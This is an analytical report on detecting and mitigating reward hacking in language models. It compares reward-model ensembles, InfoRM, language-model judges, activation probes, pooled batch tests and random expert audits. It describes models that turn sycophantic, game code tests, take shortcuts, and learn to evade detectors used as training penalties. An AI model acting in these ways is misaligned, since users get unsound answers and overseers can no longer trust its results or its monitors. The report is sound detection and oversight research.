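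*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods as ways to prevent exploits. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem.

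| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Standard reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on answers found through disagreement | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 36.1% |

Averaging reward models removed about half of the increase in sycophancy and a third of the increase in code gaming. Beigi and colleagues attribute the limits of disagreement to biases shared by reward models trained on the same data. The results fit this explanation, but the table measures how often the trained policies exploited the reward, not how often the ensemble disagreed about an exploit.

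InfoRM removed about 71% of the increase in sycophancy. This supports the idea that compression helps with exploits that read like ordinary answers, because agreeing with a mistaken user rarely looks strange. But a reward model that discourages sycophancy doesn't necessarily make the remaining sycophantic answers look like outliers.

### A test on matched pairs

Two studies compare exploits and good answers more directly, but both use labeled exploits, which a novelty detector doesn't have. Beigi and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal features of an ordinary reward model. It separated exploits from good answers with an AUROC of 82%, averaged over sycophancy, excessive length and code gaming. These features appear to contain information about exploits, even though Miao and colleagues found an ordinary reward model's outliers unreliable. Some of this separation may reflect authorship,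 because the good answers came from a preference dataset and the exploits from a policy trained to cheat.

*U-Space* (2026) uses 100 matched pairs, each with an exploited and an ordinary answer to the same task. A direction in the model's activations, derived from 70 of the pairs, also distinguished exploits that cheated in other ways. But the exploit in the example pair is easy to spot, because the answer includes a sentence addressed to the judge.

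A decisive test of the third premise would run the full InfoRM procedure on pairs that differ by one subtle flaw, like those in RewardHackBench. The good answers should come from the reference policy, because an attorney's answer might look unusual even without a flaw. Experts would make one harmful change to each answer, such as removing a necessary warning, and one harmless change of about the same size. The researchers would keep only the pairs in which the reward model under attack prefers the flawed version.

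A detector fitted on separate answers, with its threshold set to flag 1% of good answers, should flag about 10 of the good answers in 1,000 pairs. If it also flagged about 10 of the flawed answers, it would be useless against these exploits. If it flagged 500 of the flawed answers but only about 10 of the harmless edits, the third premise would fail for this kind of exploit. If it flagged 500 of the harmless edits as well, it would be responding to editing rather than harm.

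Repeating the test without the extra mapping and filtering would show whether the result depends on them. Comparing distance with InfoRM's own score would show whether distance adds anything. The test should also include subtle exploits that policies learned during training, because optimization may change an answer in ways that a careful human edit does not.

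## What else can catch exploits that novelty alarms miss

Developers fit a novelty detector only on familiar answers, so it contains no information about what exploits look like. If they have examples of exploits, or can describe them, they can build a detector specifically for those exploits. Otherwise, they can test whether a whole batch of answers has changed, or pay experts to read a random sample.

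### Language models as exploit detectors

The simplest exploit detector is a language model prompted to judge whether a piece of work is an exploit. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this with TRACE, a set of 517 transcripts of AI coding assistants at work. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and three software engineers checked them. Of the transcripts, 268 contain exploits, which span 54 kinds, and the other 249 are ordinary. When models judged each transcript by itself, GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45%. It scored 63% when it could compare several transcripts at once.

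These scores, which the paper calls detection rates, are macro F1 scores, so they don't give the share of exploits that GPT-5.2 caught. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. Macro F1 averages the F1 for exploits and the F1 for ordinary transcripts. Flagging half of these transcripts at random would score about 50%. A detector that never flagged an ordinary transcript but caught only one exploit in eight would score about 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 performed much like that detector when it judged transcripts one at a time, with perfect precision and a very low detection rate. It also improved the most, by 34 points, when it could compare transcripts.

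Models had the most trouble with exploits that depend on meaning. Once a model had flagged an exploit, it scored 60% to 95% at naming the right kind if the exploit was mechanical, but only 0% to 40% if the kind required an understanding of intent or context. Human reviewers did well on both. Models also tended to treat an exploit as acceptable if the user in the transcript had accepted the result. This would be a serious weakness in a detector for a chat assistant, because someone who asks about ibuprofen will usually accept an answer that leaves out the kidney warning. Using several models may not help much, since the three best agreed on 91% of their verdicts.

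*RH-Detect*, a benchmark from October 2026, reports more favorable results. It tested six language models on 5,021 items from six of its eleven datasets. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 96.2% and wrongly flagged 3.5% of ordinary items. The worst, GPT-5 Nano, had an AUROC of 81.7% and wrongly flagged 35%. For the four strongest models with complete results, detection rates were 25 to 28 percentage points lower on long transcripts of tool use, including TRACE, than on the other material.

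Most evidence about exploit detectors comes from code, but 45% of the items in these tests concern style gaming, in which an answer earns credit for surface features such as length or formatting. The same four models classified 91% to 95% of these items correctly. Many of the items come from School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short writing and coding tasks. Each prompt states a scoring rule with an obvious weakness, so a detector can check whether the answer caters to that rule. A question about lisinopril and ibuprofen comes with no such rule, and the developer may not know which features the reward model overvalues.

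A detector may also rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting the visible reasoning to remove mentions of the exploit reduced detectability most for exploits that resembled legitimate work. The loss may depend on the detector. In coding tests in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), showing the reasoning to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 as detectors made no difference.

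*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) sets a stricter task: the detector must identify the exact steps of an exploit in a transcript of an AI agent doing research. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average F1, 65% over 169 transcripts. It found 73% of the exploit steps, and 70% of the steps it flagged were part of an exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of the exploit steps, but 55% of the steps it flagged were part of an exploit. A reviewer could use either model to narrow a search, but would still have to read the rest of the transcript to find every step.

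With coding agents, a detector can also use records that the test environment keeps. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports 96% accuracy from such records and 36% for a detector that had only the transcript. A written answer leaves no comparable record, so the closest equivalent is a source of facts that the policy can't influence, such as a database of drug interactions.

### Detectors that read internal activations

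A language model's internal activations may contain signs of an exploit that don't appear in its text. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 coding transcripts from Qwen3-8B and labeled each one by whether the model had attempted a shortcut. They trained small classifiers on the activations that the model already computes as it writes. The best version, which also used simple features of the finished files, took about 8 milliseconds to run. It had an AUROC of 99.7% when comparing honest and dishonest attempts at the same problem, and it caught 99% of the shortcuts at a false alarm rate of 1%.

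These transcripts came from prompts that told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary. Jiang and colleagues also collected 4,000 transcripts without that permission, in a setting where the model couldn't edit the tests. Only 37 contained shortcuts. Six activation detectors, four of them versions of HackTrace, caught between 70% and 87% of the 37 and wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 0.4% of the honest transcripts, or roughly 26 to 32 exploits and 4 to 16 false alarms. Most flagged transcripts would therefore contain an exploit, whereas only one in 18 answers flagged by the novelty alarm in the earlier example was a near exploit. But the detection rates are rough because the 37 shortcuts came from only 10 problems.

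The choice of labels made a large difference. Detectors trained only on successful shortcuts were good at finding other successful ones. When the model could edit the tests, however, they ranked attempted shortcuts above honest work only 13% to 65% of the time. Most of these attempts had failed, and attempts like them had been labeled as negatives in the training data. A similar mistake is possible with written answers. If a developer labels omissions as exploits only when the answer received a high reward, the detector may learn to ignore the same omissions in low-scoring answers, even though further optimization could raise those answers' scores.

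Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, used material that includes prose. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other entirely on School of Reward Hacks. They passed activations from the last four layers through sparse autoencoders and trained linear classifiers to tell the two versions apart. They then applied the classifiers to new versions trained on mixtures of the two datasets, and GPT-4o judged which answers were exploits.

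The table shows the F1 scores, as percentages.

| Share of exploit examples in fine-tuning | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 76% | 90% |
| 10% | 87% | 84% | 86% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 87% |
| 90% | 87% | 94% | 86% |
| 100% | 90% | 96% | 78% |

The agreement with GPT-4o is fairly good, but the training labels recorded which version wrote a text, not whether the text was an exploit. The classifiers may therefore have learned other differences between the versions, such as phrasing picked up from the two datasets. Such a classifier could detect that a model has been exposed to exploit data without identifying which of its answers are bad.

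### Exploits of a new kind

HackTrace's test problems were new, but the kinds of shortcut were the ones in its training data. Wilhelm and colleagues tested new versions of their models, but the exploits came from the same dataset as before. Neither result shows how a detector would do on a kind of exploit that nobody had collected.

*Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, October 2026) measures how misleading such tests can be on images. Lee and Kang fitted detectors on familiar images and several novel datasets. The usual test includes half of a novel dataset in the fitting data and checks whether the detector recognizes the other half. The stricter test withholds the whole dataset and fits the detector on the others. They ran both tests on 11 ImageNet classifiers and six CIFAR-100 classifiers.

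The table gives the average AUROC.

| What Lee and Kang fitted | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, dataset withheld | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One setting, chosen on a separate dataset | 89.4% | 89.4% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Weights for 13 summary measurements | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Weights for all the network's features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

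With all the features, the fitted detector looked almost perfect on ImageNet, but it lost most of its advantage over the unfitted score on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than the unfitted score. It had largely learned to recognize particular datasets instead of novelty in general.

Lee and Kang explain the loss with geometry. Let $\Delta$ be the displacement from the average familiar picture to the average picture in the withheld dataset, measured in standard deviations. Let $\theta$ be the angle between $\Delta$ and the average displacement of the other novel datasets. A linear detector fitted on those others points in their average direction, so the separation it loses is

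$$\|\Delta\|\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

Suppose the new dataset is 3 standard deviations away, at an angle of 60 degrees to the fitted detector's direction. A detector using the right direction would have an AUROC of 98%. The fitted detector separates the groups by only 1.5 standard deviations, which gives 86%. The formula predicted the measured losses closely, with a correlation of 0.97 on ImageNet.

Adding parameters to the detector raised its score in the usual test but not in the stricter one. Its score fell less in the stricter test when its inputs didn't show which known class a picture resembled, and when the researchers trained it on more datasets. By analogy, a developer should collect many kinds of exploit and hold out one whole kind at a time for testing. Testing on a random split of one collection won't reveal whether the detector has learned that collection's phrasing.

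*RH-Detect* includes a version of this test for text. It fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on five of six sources and tests it on the one left out, repeating this for each source. The average AUROC rose from 85.9% to 89.5%. Performance improved on five sources but fell from 86.9% to 72.9% on School of Reward Hacks. The sources share some kinds of exploit, so even this test is easier than detecting an entirely new kind.

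The model also did badly when the format changed. After training on open-ended answers, it had an AUROC of 99.7% on other open-ended answers from the same sources, but its AUROC on multiple-choice items fell from 58.7% to 44.5%. The multiple-choice items are the only ones in the benchmark that cover sycophancy. The change of format may explain some of the failure, but we can't assume that a detector trained on one collection will work on the other.

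A model prompted, rather than trained, to detect exploits can also miss a new kind of exploit. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a simulated office task with two known kinds of exploit and a third that no prompt named. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught all 10 scripted examples of the known kinds. It flagged none of 5 examples of the unnamed kind, then none of 25 more in a preregistered replication. Its explanations usually described the action correctly but treated it as part of an unfinished task. Defining an exploit as any action that raises the score without real progress did not help.

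Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, flagged all 25 of the same examples. Given the full log, it flagged none of 25 honest failures that looked similar. But its explanations described actions that never happened, so a reviewer who checked them might have dismissed the correct flags. A program with two fixed rules caught all 14 known exploits from another part of the study but none of the unnamed kind. The study covers one task and one scripted version of the new exploit. Gemini ran with minimal reasoning, and Kezendirane did not test whether more would have helped.

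### Keeping a detector out of training

A detector can flag a missing kidney warning only if it has information that the warning belongs there. A developer who has such a detector might as well make it part of the reward. Jiang and colleagues tried this by subtracting a HackTrace score from the reward during reinforcement learning. With a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that used shortcuts fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model produced more honest solutions. With the weakest penalty they tried, 81% of passing solutions still used shortcuts.

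When the penalty came instead from a detector that counted words and phrases, the model learned to write shortcuts that the detector didn't recognize, and the detector's AUROC on the model's passing solutions fell from 96% to 14%. A HackTrace detector that wasn't used in that training run flagged 96% of the shortcuts. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a similar problem with language-model judges. The judges tended to miss exploits with certain features of writing, and those features became more common when the judges monitored training.

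These results are a reason to keep at least one detector out of the reward. If the detector used in the reward stops flagging exploits, the policy may have stopped exploiting or may have learned to avoid detection. A detector that the policy has never trained against can help distinguish the two, if it doesn't miss the same exploits as the first.

### Testing a batch of answers

A pooled test checks whether a batch of answers differs on average from reference answers. The share of outliers that Miao and colleagues tracked with InfoRM is one pooled measure. Pooling helps because random variation averages out while a consistent shift remains. In the 512-feature example, an exploit raised the squared Mahalanobis distance by 9, and the standard deviation among ordinary answers was 32. The average over 1,000 answers has a standard error of $32/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 1. If every answer in the batch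 is an exploit, the average rises by about 9 standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

The advantage shrinks quickly when only some answers are exploits. If their share is $q$ and the batch contains $n$ answers, the rise in standard errors is

$$\frac{9\,q\,\sqrt{n}}{32}$$

With 10% exploits in 1,000 answers, this comes to 0.9. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the change only about 22% of the time. To detect it 95% of the time, a developer would need about 14,000 answers. With 1% exploits, the developer would need about 1.4 million, because a tenfold drop in the exploit rate requires a hundred times as many answers.

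A better statistic can reduce these numbers. The test above measures each answer's distance and then averages the distances. A developer can instead average each of the 512 features over the batch and measure how far that average answer is from the reference mean. The exploits, which make up 10% of the batch, move the average of the first feature by 0.3 standard deviations. This adds 90 to the squared distance after it is multiplied by 1,000 to put it on the original scale. The scaled squared distance has a standard deviation of about 32 across ordinary batches, so the test detects the change about 80% of the time.

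This improvement requires the exploits to shift the features in the same direction. If half of them raise the first feature and half lower it, the average doesn't move. A consistent habit such as dropping warnings might produce a common shift, but a collection of unrelated factual errors probably wouldn't. The improvement also disappears when exploits are rare. If only 1% of the answers are exploits, the squared distance of the average answer rises by just 0.9.

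A developer can also pool only the highest-reward answers, where exploits should be more common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are exploits and 50 of those are among the 100 highest-scoring answers. The original distance, averaged over these 100, rises by 4.5, or 1.4 standard errors, and the chance of detecting the change goes from 22% to 41%. The developer has to compare these answers with the highest-scoring reference answers, since high-scoring answers may differ from the rest even without optimization.

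All these calculations assume independent answers. If a batch contains ten answers to each of 100 questions, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers carry only as much information as 182 independent ones. The 9 standard errors then become fewer than 4. Using the same questions for both policies and comparing the answers question by question removes much of this problem. Using the same questions also prevents a change in what users ask from setting off the alarm.

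A pooled alarm doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. The average changes whether the optimized policy starts adding the kidney warning to answers that used to lack it or starts removing the warning. A pooled test would also flag at once the stock openings described in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, although many of the answers with those openings were truthful.

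A pooled test also finds only changes in the features it measures. OpenAI found the goblin mentions by counting words, but in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), word counts did not separate the exploited training runs from the others. A developer could test hundreds of features, but each would then need a stricter threshold, as when a detector checks an answer's features one by one.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how pooled measures can detect exploitation when quality is known. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction-following and health questions, using a language-model grader's score plus a bonus for one known stylistic bias as the reward. At each step, they measured the average gap between the full reward and the score without the bonus, and how often the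 biased feature appeared in high-scoring answers. They considered exploitation to have started once both measures had risen past set thresholds.

Exploitation appeared in six of the eight combinations of dataset and bias, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to start earlier when the biased feature was more common in good answers at the beginning of training. Novelty alarms are unlikely to flag such a feature, because good answers already have it. Outside an experiment, developers don't know the bias and have no score that excludes it, but they can approximate one by asking experts to judge a sample of answers.

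### Random audits

In a random audit, experts read a random sample of answers and look for bad ones. It doesn't matter whether an exploit is near or far, or whether anyone has met that kind before, as long as the auditors recognize it. If a share $r$ of answers are exploits and auditors recognize a share $s$ of those they read, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ answers is

$$1-(1-rs)^n$$

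The table shows how many answers auditors must read for a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit.

| Exploit rate | Auditors recognize every exploit | Auditors recognize half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

An expert who spends three minutes per answer needs about 15 hours to read 299 answers and about 30 hours to read 598. If the exploit rate falls tenfold, an audit needs about ten times as many answers, while the pooled tests need about a hundred times as many. Audits therefore need far fewer answers when exploits are rare, although reading an answer takes an expert much longer than computing a distance takes a computer.

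The figures for auditors who recognize half of the exploits they read assume that each exploit has an independent 50% chance of being recognized. But recognition may depend on the auditor. Suppose half of the available auditors know that lisinopril and ibuprofen interact and the other half don't. If one randomly chosen auditor reads all 299 answers, the chance of finding the missing warning is half of 95%, or 47.5%, and a larger sample can't raise it above 50%. Dividing the same 299 answers among many auditors raises the chance to about 78%.

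If recognition does vary independently, giving each auditor different answers takes fewer readings than having two auditors read the same ones. Two auditors reading the same answers would recognize 75% of exploits, so they would need 398 answers for a 95% chance of recognizing at least one. That is 796 readings, compared with 598 when each answer is read once. Second readings are more useful for settling whether a suspected exploit is real.

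Auditors could also recognize some kinds of exploits less often than others, and a larger audit doesn't help with a kind they never notice. Optimization can make exploits harder to notice, as in the study by Wen and colleagues. Auditors therefore have to consider what an answer leaves out as well as check its claims. A developer can estimate how often auditors recognize flaws by secretly adding answers with known flaws to the audit, but the estimate applies only to similar flaws.

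An audit that finds no exploits still puts an upper limit on the exploit rate. If auditors who recognize every exploit find none in 299 answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If they recognize only half of exploits, the limit is about 2%.

Finding an exploit is easier than showing that optimization made it more common. Suppose auditors find three missing warnings in 299 answers from the optimized policy and none in 299 from the reference policy. If the two policies had the same rate, all three would come from the optimized policy about one time in eight. If there were five missing warnings, the chance that all came from the optimized policy would fall to about one in 32. If the optimized policy's exploit rate is 1%, auditors would need to read about 500 answers from each policy to expect five exploits from the optimized one.

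Developers can also divide the auditors' time between random answers and answers that an exploit detector has flagged. Suppose 10,000 answers contain 50 exploits of a known kind and 50 of a new kind. The detector catches 80% of the known kind, none of the new kind, and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary answers. Auditors who read the 139 flagged answers can find 40 exploits, whereas 139 random answers would contain one or two. But to have a 95% chance of finding an exploit of the new kind, auditors who recognize it on sight still have to read about 600 random answers.
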